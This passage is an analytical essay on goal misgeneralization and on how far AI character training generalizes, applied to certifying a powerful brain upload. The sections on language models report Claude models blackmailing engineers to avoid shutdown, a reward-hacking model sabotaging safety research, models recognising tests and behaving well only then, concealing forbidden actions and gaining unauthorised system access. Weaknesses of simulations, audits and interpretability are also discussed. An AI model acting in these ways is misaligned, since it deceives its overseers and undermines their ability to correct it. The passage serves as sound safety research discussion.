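In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and a training procedure strengthens whatever tends to earn a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program this way to play a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers generated 100,000 levels and put the coin at the far right of each one, beside a wall.

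After 200 million time steps of training, the player reliably reached the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The player still dodged and jumped well, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

On every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. More levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals, just as a million audits can't distinguish candidate A, who is always fair, from candidate B, who is fair only when accountable. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only looked like the intended one in training.

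Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the player was heading to the right or heading for the wall. They made the wall passable, and the player went straight through all 114 times it got there. But a separate part of the system, which estimated how much reward was coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Someone who inspected only those estimates would have expected the player to stop there.

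When the researchers put the coin in a random place on just 2 percent of the training levels, the player went for the coin far more often in the tests. Varying the coin's place more helped further.

A system can also fail in a new situation because it loses its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares this failure with goal misgeneralization, using an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. Doing nothing would have scored about zero, so the agent's skill made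 the result worse.

The scoring was right in both games, unlike in specification gaming, where the scoring is wrong. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a boat race in which OpenAI rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course. The program earned the most points by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire, and it never finished the race. The CoinRun player, by contrast, did badly by its makers' score, which still counted only coins. Similarly, a police force that pays its officers per arrest will get needless arrests because the pay scheme is faulty. An officer who learned honesty under supervision but steals on the first night alone is closer to the CoinRun player.

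*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the score developers train a system on usually only approximates what they want, and that training instils even that score only approximately. The resulting gap between what developers want and what the system pursues may do little harm in many situations but cause serious failures once the system optimises strongly. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what people care about when someone optimises for it hard enough.

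Talk of a program's goals can sound like guesswork, so Langosco and colleagues give a definition that needs only its behaviour. Let τ be the path that a program takes in the new situation. They calculate p_agt(τ), the probability of that path if the program is heading for some goal, averaged over the possible goals, and p_dev(τ), its probability if the program has only a fixed set of reactions. The program's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward and, on average,

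p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They tried this on paths they had constructed on a small grid. When the paths led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the probability that the program was goal-directed was 0.9999, as high as for paths to the right place. For a program that had memorized one route and moved at random when off it, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger systems, and nobody could do it for a brain. Still, it shows that researchers can describe a program as pursuing the wrong goal without assuming that the program wants anything.

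In 2023 Hadshar could fairly call the known examples of goal misgeneralization "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful".

### How far character training carries

Large language models have since provided much better evidence, because developers train them to have a good character and people then use them in situations that the training didn't cover.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. Training on the same code had no comparable effect when the user in the examples said it was for a computer security class.

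This isn't quite goal misgeneralization, since the researchers rewarded insecure code and got it. But the training affected behaviour far beyond code, and the model seems to have generalized the bad intention that the code implied. OpenAI researchers later traced the effect partly to a pattern of internal activity that is also strong when a model processes text about morally dubious characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples mostly undid it. Late in 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage safety research. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Anthropic has since proposed a "persona selection model", according to which training largely selects one of the many characters a model has learned from human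 writing.

If people worked like this, a ruler's first dishonest decision might make the ruler dishonest in general. Hartshorne and May's tests suggest that children, at least, are less consistent than that.

A certifier would be more interested in whether good conduct spreads. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, some of which had blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid a shutdown. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it still misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

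| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those | about 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises a user on the user's own dilemma | about 1% |

The examples of resisting temptation helped least, even though they were very close to the test and every one showed the right behaviour. The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, but they matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, so the quality of the reasoning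 made most of the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate, broader audit. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the audit results, whereas the advice training improved both. They warn that training close to the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very unlike the test it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Engineers who tried to improve an upload by training it on the temptations the certifier uses could easily make the same mistake.

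The researchers attribute this to earlier safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations. When a model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had absorbed before that training, including stories in which AIs behave badly. It misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. A person with no training for absolute power might similarly fall back on what they had picked up about how rulers behave.

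These results are encouraging, but the new situations were still fictional dilemmas, and a model may recognise them as such. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of models, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 once scored 0 percent for misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests when it had recognised that they were tests.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had found in May that some training generalizes much further than other training, which is compatible with most of it not generalizing very far.

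*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet can be reliable enough for practical use even outside the range of their training data. It suggests that the same might be true of AI systems with strange motives. A powerful upload, though, would have to be reliable enough even in the rare decisions that nobody could reverse.

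Questionnaires are a worse guide to language models than to people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han and colleagues (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and then tested them on tasks that measured traits such as risk-taking, honesty and flattery. Training had made the models' answers stable and humanlike, but the answers did not reliably predict what the models did. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its answers a great deal and its conduct much less. People's self-ratings for honesty do predict lying, though weakly, perhaps because people can remember being tempted.

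### The parallel with upbringing

Parents can't see a child's motives directly. They approve of what looks good and punish what looks bad, and hope that the child learns to be good. A proxy goal is one that earns the same feedback as the intended goal during training, as "go right" did in CoinRun:

| | The CoinRun player | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100,000 levels | Childhood, school and work |
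| Feedback | 10 points for the coin | Approval and punishment |
| Intended goal | Get the coin | Be good |
| Proxy goal | Go right | Be good while answerable |
| Why the goals look alike | The coin is always on the right | Somebody can nearly always object |
| What separates them | The coin moves | Nobody can object any longer |

On this view, candidate B's upbringing resembled the CoinRun agent's training, because B was never in a situation where the fair choice and the safe choice differed. B may sincerely believe in fairness, just as the CoinRun agent wasn't pretending to go for the coin during training.

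In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an AI agent behaved in a way that resembles political ambition. It moved through a maze collecting keys, each of which could open one chest, and earned points only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up another key. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it had.

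Money and allies are usually scarce in politics, as keys were in that maze. A politician who wants power to help people and one who wants power for its own sake will both spend most days raising funds and winning supporters. An observer could tell them apart only once they had more power than they needed.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster the more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more points, so its training was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". When it became skilful enough to chop quickly, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave them alone when only a few remained. In versions where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the loss was permanent.

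The agent's own growing skill, not a change in its surroundings, took it outside the situations in which the two goals led to the same behavior. A minister who pushes every reform through as fast as possible may do little harm at human speed, because drafting takes months and people have time to complain. At a thousand times that speed, the same minister could replace a country's laws before anyone had read the new ones.

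### Where the parallel weakens

Children spend a good deal of time unwatched. Alone in the kitchen with her brother's birthday money, a girl who has learned to be good may act differently from one who has learned to be good only while answerable. In CoinRun, it was enough for the goals to differ in 2 percent of levels, but the game still gave points only for the coin on those levels. In the kitchen, nobody is there to give feedback, and the girl gains the money if she takes it. An upbringing that worked only through approval and punishment would teach her to steal when she was alone.

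Yet the private die-roll experiments suggest that most people don't cheat whenever they can. Something other than outside feedback must be restraining them, most likely motives that people are born with or develop very easily, such as sympathy and guilt. The CoinRun player had nothing like these motives, and their presence in people is the best reason to think that many people really do learn to be good.

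Those motives also have a limited range. People feel more sympathy for one crying child than for a column of figures, and a ruler knows most of the people a policy harms only as figures. Langosco and colleagues mention that evolution can also be seen as a training process. It favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced people who care about food and love, and who often choose to have few children or none. Judged by number of descendants, human values are already a case of goal misgeneralization. Most people are glad of it, which shows that a goal can be good even if the training process didn't select for it. The example also shows that inborn motives can lead to quite different results when living conditions change.

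People can also reflect on their values, whereas the CoinRun player couldn't ask whether it was after coins or just running to the right. Someone who reads about Milgram's volunteers can resolve to refuse a terrible order. The advice training that worked well on Claude gives some reason to think that understanding why an act is wrong generalizes better than practice at avoiding it. But many students in the Swiss experiments on power broke a rule they had endorsed.

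AI systems and people also learn differently. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge number of numerical connections a little at a time in whatever direction would have raised the score. A child can learn from a story, an argument or a single humiliation. This difference might make goal misgeneralization less common in people, but it doesn't rule it out, because Shah and colleagues' account applies to any learner for which two different rules would do equally well in training.

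Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour proxies that are simple or often rewarded. The rule "be good while answerable" is more complicated than "be good", because B has to keep track of who could object, which favours A. However, "stay out of trouble" is simpler than either, is rewarded every day, and would make someone behave just like B.

An upload would keep the brain that produced the tested conduct, but the CoinRun player also kept the same network when Langosco and colleagues changed only the coin's position. A human brain is much like other human brains, which gives it one advantage over an artificial network. Historians and psychologists know a lot about how people behave in wars, prisons and palaces, whereas an AI system might pass the same tests for reasons unlike any person's.

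That advantage may not be worth much. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, asks whether it would be better to rely on the values a median human would reach after ideal reflection or on those an older model, Claude 3 Opus, would reach. Its author thinks it would be a close call.

The parallel shows how a flawless record could come from the wrong goal, but we can't infer from it how many people have learned that goal. Even if a certifier were sure of having found A, A's values might stop working in a situation far enough from ordinary life.

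### Good values in unfamiliar situations

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that human values may fail under distribution shift just as machine-learning systems do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Systems that learn from examples often behave badly on inputs unlike those examples, and someone who searches for such inputs can usually find them.
2. Human minds consist at least partly of systems that learned in a similar way, and nobody designed them with much foresight.
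3. There is no obvious reason why the parts that make value judgements should be an exception.
4. So if people gained too much power too quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might no longer apply or might give essentially random answers.

Dai was mainly worried about people whose AI systems serve them faithfully. Such a system could give them power they weren't ready for. In trying to learn what they liked best, it could discover pleasures they couldn't resist, and it could also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. A fast upload could do all of this to itself. With a thousand subjective years to think about ethics in each calendar year, it would come across many more arguments than any philosopher has, and some of the most convincing might be mistaken.

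Dai came to suspect that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly almost everywhere outside it. That would be worse than the occasional flaws many people would agree human judgement has. If he is right, a few more tests around the edges of ordinary life would not help a certifier much.

One AI safety researcher replied that the comparison is weaker than it looks. People have quick intuitions, which probably fail in strange situations, but they can also reason explicitly and notice when an intuition has stopped making sense. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepted that people can use each to check the other, and that they feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. Dai cited cults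 and Nazism as examples of people exploiting this in others, and expected the check to fail more often against anything better at persuasion.

Explicit reasoning may not work as well for values as it does for science. A physicist with a wrong theory eventually gets a result that contradicts it. Yudkowsky, quoted in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, says that reality "hits back" against wrong predictions but not against values that fit the familiar cases and go wrong elsewhere. An upload that reasoned its way to a terrible policy might predict every consequence correctly and find no reason in them to reconsider.

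Another critic doubted that values can fail at all, because if a person's values are the standard for judging what is good for that person to do, it is hard to see what would make them wrong. The critic expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations instead of ranking them at random. Dai answered that some values seem more arbitrary than others. A preference someone had only because a cosmic ray once struck their brain wouldn't carry much authority, and a random extension of their values to an alien case might be no better.

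A certifier doesn't need to settle this. People who live under an upload care about what it will do to them, so certification has failed if the upload adopts a policy that would horrify everyone who took part in the testing, even if the policy is perfectly faithful to the upload's values. Indifference to something that mattered to everyone else could be just as bad.

### When kindness has no settled meaning

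Sometimes there may be no right answer for a good person to find. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where a rule relies on a concept that breaks up as somebody's picture of the world becomes more detailed or their situation changes. One reader gave the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs. "Cat" and "black" go together perfectly until the program sees a white cat. Moral concepts can break up in the same way. People once cared a great deal about honour, which has since divided into several narrower ideas, and it isn't clear what somebody who had promised to defend honour should now do.

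An upload in power would meet such cases at once. Most people think that killing is wrong and that each citizen should have one vote, but they learned these rules in a world where nobody had a backup or could become a thousand people overnight. Deleting a copy that has run for an hour might be murder, or it might be more like forgetting an hour of one's life. If a citizen makes a thousand copies, giving each copy a vote would let the rich buy elections, while giving them one vote to share would leave 999 people without a say. Even the kindest candidate that testers had examined could be unsure what kindness required in these cases.

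Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people haven't yet spelled out from preferences that are undefined. Asking more questions helps with the first kind but might not help with the second, because the answer could depend on how the questioner frames the question. To look for undefined preferences in an upload, testers could restore the same saved state many times, raise the same considerations in different orders, and see whether the upload reached the same decision each time. If it approved of deleting copies only when testers mentioned the backups first, it would have no settled view on deletion for them to certify.

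Armstrong is fairly hopeful, because people don't need a moral theory for every possible universe. They only need to extend their values to the next situation they meet, and they can avoid some situations. For example, nobody has to work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody creates one. Another reader suggested that feeling torn often marks the point where values have splintered, and that a good assistant would slow down and ask for help when it felt that way. This is sensible advice for an upload too, but it only helps if the upload does feel torn, and many rulers have made unprecedented decisions without any sign of doubt.

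Carlsmith considers what happens when someone pushes a set of values to its limit, and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through a city center and then end up in opposite suburbs. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who care most about individual rights all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. With unlimited power, the utilitarians might fill the universe with blissfully happy drugged rats, and the believers might have everyone sing hymns forever. Carlsmith adds that utilitarians who want to maximize happiness and those who only want to prevent suffering can be alike in nearly every other way, yet the first group's ideal universe is full of bliss and the second's is empty. It would be hard to tell any of these people apart by testing them on ordinary cases.

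Small differences in values don't always have such large effects. Suppose two people's ratings of possible outcomes follow normal curves and correlate at 0.9. If the first person picks their favorite of a hundred outcomes, it will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean by their own ratings and about 2.3 by the second person's. With a million outcomes to choose from, those figures rise to 4.9 and 4.4. More power to choose is good for both people as long as the correlation holds.

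The pessimistic argument therefore depends on the correlation failing among outcomes that only a very powerful mind could bring about. If it fell to zero there, the outcome the first person liked best would on average be no better for the second person than a random one from that range. Ratings of familiar outcomes can't show whether the correlation would fail. Carlsmith acknowledges that anyone who makes this argument must explain when and why it would.

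Carlsmith's essay shows how the argument could lead to the conclusion that nobody else can be trusted with power, but Carlsmith does not draw that conclusion. Taken far enough, the argument implies that each person should distrust everyone whose values differ slightly from their own, including their own future self if reading a good book changed their values. Carlsmith expects that a great many people would make a much better future than an AI with a worthless goal would, and is wary of judging anyone by what they would do as dictator of the universe. But someone certifying an upload with vast power has to judge something close to that.

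In a discussion of the essay under the heading *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, participants consider why people with different values get along as well as they do. One argues that if such differences were so dangerous, ordinary population growth would be a disaster, since every birth adds someone with different values. Another replies that everyday life is nothing like ruling the universe, and that most people care about each other for their own sake. This participant adds that perhaps 1 percent treat others purely as a means, and that even this many do a lot of damage.

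The first participant thinks people act mainly out of self-interest. Adam Smith observed that the baker provides people's dinner out of regard for his own interest, not benevolence. A selfish baker still sells good bread and obeys the law, because he needs customers tomorrow and can't be sure of getting away with fraud. Self-interest and benevolence can both explain what people see in the shop, but they lead to different predictions about a baker who no longer needs customers and whom nobody can punish.

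## Which kinds of assurance could survive the change of scale

People who found certification too risky could raise an upload's power gradually, test it in a simulation of the post, read its motives from its software, keep it close to the conditions they had tested, or limit how much harm any one mind could do. Each method still relies on something staying the same as power grows, because predictions outside the tested range can't be justified otherwise. But some methods need much less to stay the same than certification does.

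### Twenty doublings

Suppose a government wants an upload that has run a village of 300 people to run a country of 300 million. The village is a poor guide to how the upload would use a million times as much power. But testers could reach that scale by doubling the population about 20 times and studying the upload's conduct at each stage. They would then never have to predict what it would do with more than twice the power they had already seen it use. Measured in doublings, each extrapolation would also be smaller relative to the range already observed, since the second doubling follows only one other, while the twentieth follows 19.

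The testers need to decide in advance what would make them stop. For example, they might observe 300 serious temptations at each stage, continue only if the upload resists them all, and otherwise return it to the previous stage. They should set this rule early because after 12 good stages many people will depend on the upload, and a single lapse will seem excusable.

By the rule of three, 300 clean trials still allow a failure rate of up to 1 percent, so passing a stage doesn't show that the upload is very safe. Testing at each stage is better at catching a gradual decline. Suppose the upload gives in to one temptation in a million in the village, and this rate doubles whenever its power does. By the twentieth doubling it would give in every time. But the testers would have a better than 99 percent chance of stopping it by the thirteenth, when it governed about 2.5 million people and still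 resisted 99 temptations in 100.

Conduct might also change at a threshold. Water cooled one degree at a time shows no ice until it reaches freezing point, and candidate C, who is honest until C commands an army, would give no more warning. Sixteen clean stages can't rule out a threshold at the seventeenth. But if the upload starts selling contracts at that stage, the testers can find out and withdraw the power they added, even if they didn't foresee the change. Raising power gradually therefore lets them rely less on prediction and more on correction, as long as the trouble shows while they are watching and they can still reverse the step.

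Problems may take longer to appear than a stage lasts. The Brazilian mayors stole less while they could still run for re-election, and an ambitious upload has a similar reason to behave well while it can still be promoted. Testers could hide which promotion was the last, but the upload would probably notice when nobody could demote it any more.

At some step the upload would control enough of the police, the money and the computers that nobody could take its power back. In a 2025 talk about AI, Carlsmith calls this kind of problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can learn as much as they like from situations in which a system could not take over, but they can't let it take over, then rewind and retrain it. Every later system that gets the same chance must also decline to take over. The population only doubles at this step, but the chance of removing the upload falls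 to zero. Candidate B, who is fair only when accountable, could pass all the earlier stages and fail here. The testers might not know which step it was, since they could still believe they were able to remove the upload after losing the power to do so.

Carlsmith sees some hope of getting something right the first time. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, and most of us could hand a gun to a close friend without expecting him to shoot us. But Carlsmith points out that the friend would go to prison if he did, and there is also a long record of what people like him do with guns. Carlsmith also suggests making a system more capable while it still has no opportunity to do harm, and getting to know it before giving it that opportunity. Engineers who followed this advice would first speed up and copy an upload in the laboratory, so that they did not face a new kind of mind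 and a new level of power at the same time.

### Rehearsing absolute power

In a simulation, testers could watch an upload take a step that would be irreversible in reality, and then undo it. They would build a false country, let the upload conclude that nobody could remove it from power, and see what it did. Then they would restore its saved state and try again with a different country. The method assumes that the upload would treat the real country as it treated the false ones. The upload would have to believe that each false country was real, and each would have to contain whatever it is about power that changes people.

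Simulations can expose misconduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that some AI models acting on their own in high-stakes simulations secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A simulation that finds no misconduct is harder to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Its main disagreement was that the model might have noticed it was being tested, which would weaken the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

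Repeating a trial helps less when the upload can recognize each repetition by the same flaw. Suppose a dishonest upload recognizes nine in ten false countries as false and misbehaves in the rest. If its success in each trial is independent of the others, it has only a 0.5 percent chance of passing 50 trials. But the false countries may share a flaw, such as citizens who never do anything surprising. An upload restored from the same state could notice that flaw every time, and then 50 passes would be little better evidence than one.

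Even in a perfect simulation, an upload would have good reason to suspect a test, because it knows that it is software and that its makers test it. If they run a thousand trials for every real transfer of power, an upload that can't tell the difference should put the chance that any given transfer is real at about one in a thousand. A selfish upload would then behave well in every trial out of prudence. The same doubt might restrain it once it held real power, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, mention leaving an emulation unsure whether the testing has ended as a possible safeguard. This would work only until the upload found convincing evidence that its power was real, and a fast upload could search for what it would experience as centuries.

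The simulated citizens might not fool an upload that talked to them for years if they were simple programs. But engineers who made them as convincing as real people might have made real people, and a cruel candidate would then have real victims. The simulation would also have to stay sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. After a similar mistake, an upload that believed it commanded an army could do a lot of damage.

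Even if the trials worked, it might be wrong to run them. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company repeatedly makes Emma believe that she has escaped into the real world, then gives her chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and starts again. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values survive them. She goes through about ten million years of this, in just under two calendar years, before customers can use her.

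Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs Emma, including deceiving her, watching her constantly, making her suffer and destroying many copies of her, each arguably a person. The company can't easily plead self-defence, because it created the danger it is guarding against. It also couldn't make amends by giving the final Emma a pleasant life, because that does nothing for the copies it deleted. Bradley and Saad conclude that people should delay making such minds until they have resolved these problems.

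An upload of a volunteer would be in a better position than Emma, who never agreed to anything. The volunteer could consent before the scan to being deceived, restarted and deleted. But the copy that wakes up in the false country and loses its family there can't withdraw, because it doesn't know it is in a trial. Whether the volunteer can consent on its behalf depends partly on whether they are the same person. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and makes an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who saw deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening might consent sincerely, but people with that view are not obviously more fit to govern.

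Showing that failures are rarer than one in 100 million would take 300 million staged temptations, and each one would involve deceiving a mind and then erasing what followed. Testers who thought this unethical would have to accept a much weaker bound on the failure rate.

### Reading the values instead of the conduct

Inspectors who could read an upload's values directly wouldn't have to deceive it. They would have a complete record of what every simulated neuron did, something no neuroscientist has ever had. To predict conduct from this record, they would need to know which patterns of activity amount to caring about something rather than just thinking about it. They would also need to know how those patterns compete when honesty means giving up something else the upload cares about, how experience changes them, and whether anything now inactive would become active once the upload had power.

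An upload's values may not be stored in any single place that an inspector could examine. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether future institutions could last for millions of years, notes that people seem to store their values as a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If so, an inspector who wanted to know how an upload would treat 300 million people would have to work out how the whole mixture would lead it to act in that situation, and the upload itself would not know either.

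Partial knowledge might still be useful. Candidate B keeps track of who could object, so some activity in B's brain must represent that. If inspectors found that activity, they could switch it off and see whether B became unfair, without having to build a false country. AI researchers can already do something similar but cruder. Carlsmith describes how researchers found the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model and turned it up, which made the model connect everything to the bridge.

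Researchers have also tested whether inspectors can find a deliberately hidden motive. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a language model, then asked separate teams to discover it by questioning the model and examining its internal activity. Three of the four teams succeeded. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. In both cases the researchers had planted the fault and knew there was something to find. A certifier wouldn't know whether a model had a flaw, and any flaw might be of a kind nobody has named.

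Methods for reading a model's concepts are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a technique that shows what a model is representing partway through its computation and finds the intermediate steps of its reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. But these methods can identify a concept without revealing the motive behind it. An inspector who sees that an upload is thinking of a bribe can't tell from that alone whether the upload is tempted by it or planning to report it.

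Several leading researchers have meanwhile become less ambitious. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains that the team at Google DeepMind has turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific practical problems. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand fully how its models work. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should be enough to get by, if other methods fill the gaps. At that rate, an inspector would miss any given concept at any given moment about 19 percent of the time. The inspector would have many chances to notice a conspiracy that takes months, but few to notice a decision to refuse to step down, which might take a second.

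Inspectors also cannot check their reading simply by asking. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary language model with no planted hidden objective gave false confessions to four of 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and trained behaviour. In one of them, it said it had a hidden objective. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. An upload would do most of its thinking that way.

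AI researchers can examine every number inside their models and still can't say in general what those models would do in a new situation. People inspecting a complete recording of an uploaded brain would probably have the same problem, at least at first. Inspection could still become the best kind of assurance, because it might show why an upload behaves well, and therefore whether that reason would still apply once the upload has power.

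### Staying close to the tested conditions

If testers can't predict what an upload would do far outside the conditions they tested, they can try to keep it within those conditions. It could run at human speed as a single copy, work with human colleagues who argued with it, and return to a saved state every year or so. An upload that governed a country this way would be much like a human president, so the record of human presidents and prime ministers would apply to it. That record is mixed, but there is no record at all for a thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed.

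This plan depends on people holding fixed the conditions that determine conduct. Human company, for example, would help only if the upload's colleagues were not afraid to contradict it. The upload's power would also be far outside the tested range, unless it were given only as much as people have held before.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could save the original state of a mind and, when facing a new or very important question, start a fresh copy, tell it only what it needed to know and ask what to do. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the question, so that no single briefing decided the answer. Taking a majority vote among minds with slightly different histories would also reduce the effect of random drift. If each of nine such minds had a 10 percent chance of having drifted into the wrong answer, independently of the others,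 most of them would be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time. Voting would not correct a flaw in the saved state, because every copy would start with it.

Restoring an uploaded ruler to a saved state would erase its memory of everything since the save. If it ran at a thousand times human speed and was restored after each year of its own experience, this would happen about every nine hours. Someone would then have to tell it which treaties it had signed and whom it had learned not to trust, and whoever wrote that summary would hold much of its power. The upload could also never learn from a mistake that takes ten years to show, because it would never remember more than a year past the save.

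A very cautious institution could go further and keep its minds away from any situation in which their values might shift or give no clear answer. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that in the extreme this would mean halting philosophy, and perhaps technology and social change. Such a halt would also preserve errors. If people in 1800 had saved the values of their most admired statesmen and restored them every year, slavery might have lasted much longer. According to the same report, an institution with no rivals could use saved minds to keep its original aims for millions of years.

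Bradley and Saad would count some of these restrictions as wrongful stunting, although an upload held to human speed is no worse off in that respect than anyone else. Competition is a greater practical threat to the restrictions. Shulman expects an economy run by uploads to double perhaps every few weeks, so a country that limited them could soon be much weaker than one that didn't, and might drop its limits to keep up. A speed limit is therefore reliable only to the extent that the governments enforcing it keep to their agreement.

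### Limiting what one mind can do

A country could give an upload one ministry instead of the whole government, limit it to a four-year term, and let a court dismiss it sooner. People would then need to predict only whether the upload could get unlimited power, not whether it would use that power fairly.

Carlsmith gives the example of an office worker who has access to the company's accounts. The company doesn't rely on the worker being a saint, because it also has security systems, and the worker has a reputation to lose and could go to prison. Suppose the worker cares about nothing except the money. Let q be the chance of getting away with the theft, G the gain and P the penalty. The worker steals if

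q · G > (1 − q) · P.

If the chance of getting away with it is 50 percent, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to prevent the theft. At 99 percent, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain, and if the worker is certain to get away with it, no penalty is enough. Carlsmith warns that as the gap in power between AI systems and people widens, more ways of taking power become likely to succeed. The same would happen with an upload that could plan for years between inspections.

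A fixed term of office does little to limit a ruler who runs at high speed. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience a four-year term as 4,000 years, and voters would have to hold an election every 35 hours to hold one after every four years of its experience. At five times human speed, the highest estimate for the first uploads, a four-year term would feel like 20 years, which is long, but human rulers have held power for that long.

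Speed helps less with anything that happens at a physical pace. Soldiers take hours to cross a country and a power station takes years to build, whoever gives the orders. People who controlled the electricity and the computers could still switch off a much faster mind, if they realised in time that they needed to and it hadn't already persuaded them not to.

Otherwise, only minds of similar speed could keep watch. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different upload. They could check a treaty with joint teams containing copies from both sides. Each member could independently warn the world about a violation, and the teams could send only short, public messages, which would make secret codes difficult. The teams would regularly return to a saved state to keep inspectors from remembering either country's military secrets. Shulman thinks larger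 versions of this scheme could join many such governments into one.

Dividing power among several uploads changes what testers have to predict. They can tolerate one council member with a bad character, but they need to know that most members won't fail together or conspire. Copies of one mind would be useless for this purpose, and even different people may share the same weaknesses. Ordinary citizens would also depend on fast guardians whose work they couldn't follow. Auditors, courts and voters could keep up if the guardians ran at human speed too, so most of the other restrictions depend on a speed limit.

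Dividing power protects everyone from a ruler whom the testers have misjudged, which no amount of testing can do. Carlsmith says that people might come to trust AI systems about as much as they trust each other, but adds that nobody should give a human being the option of disempowering humanity either.

### A safety case for an upload

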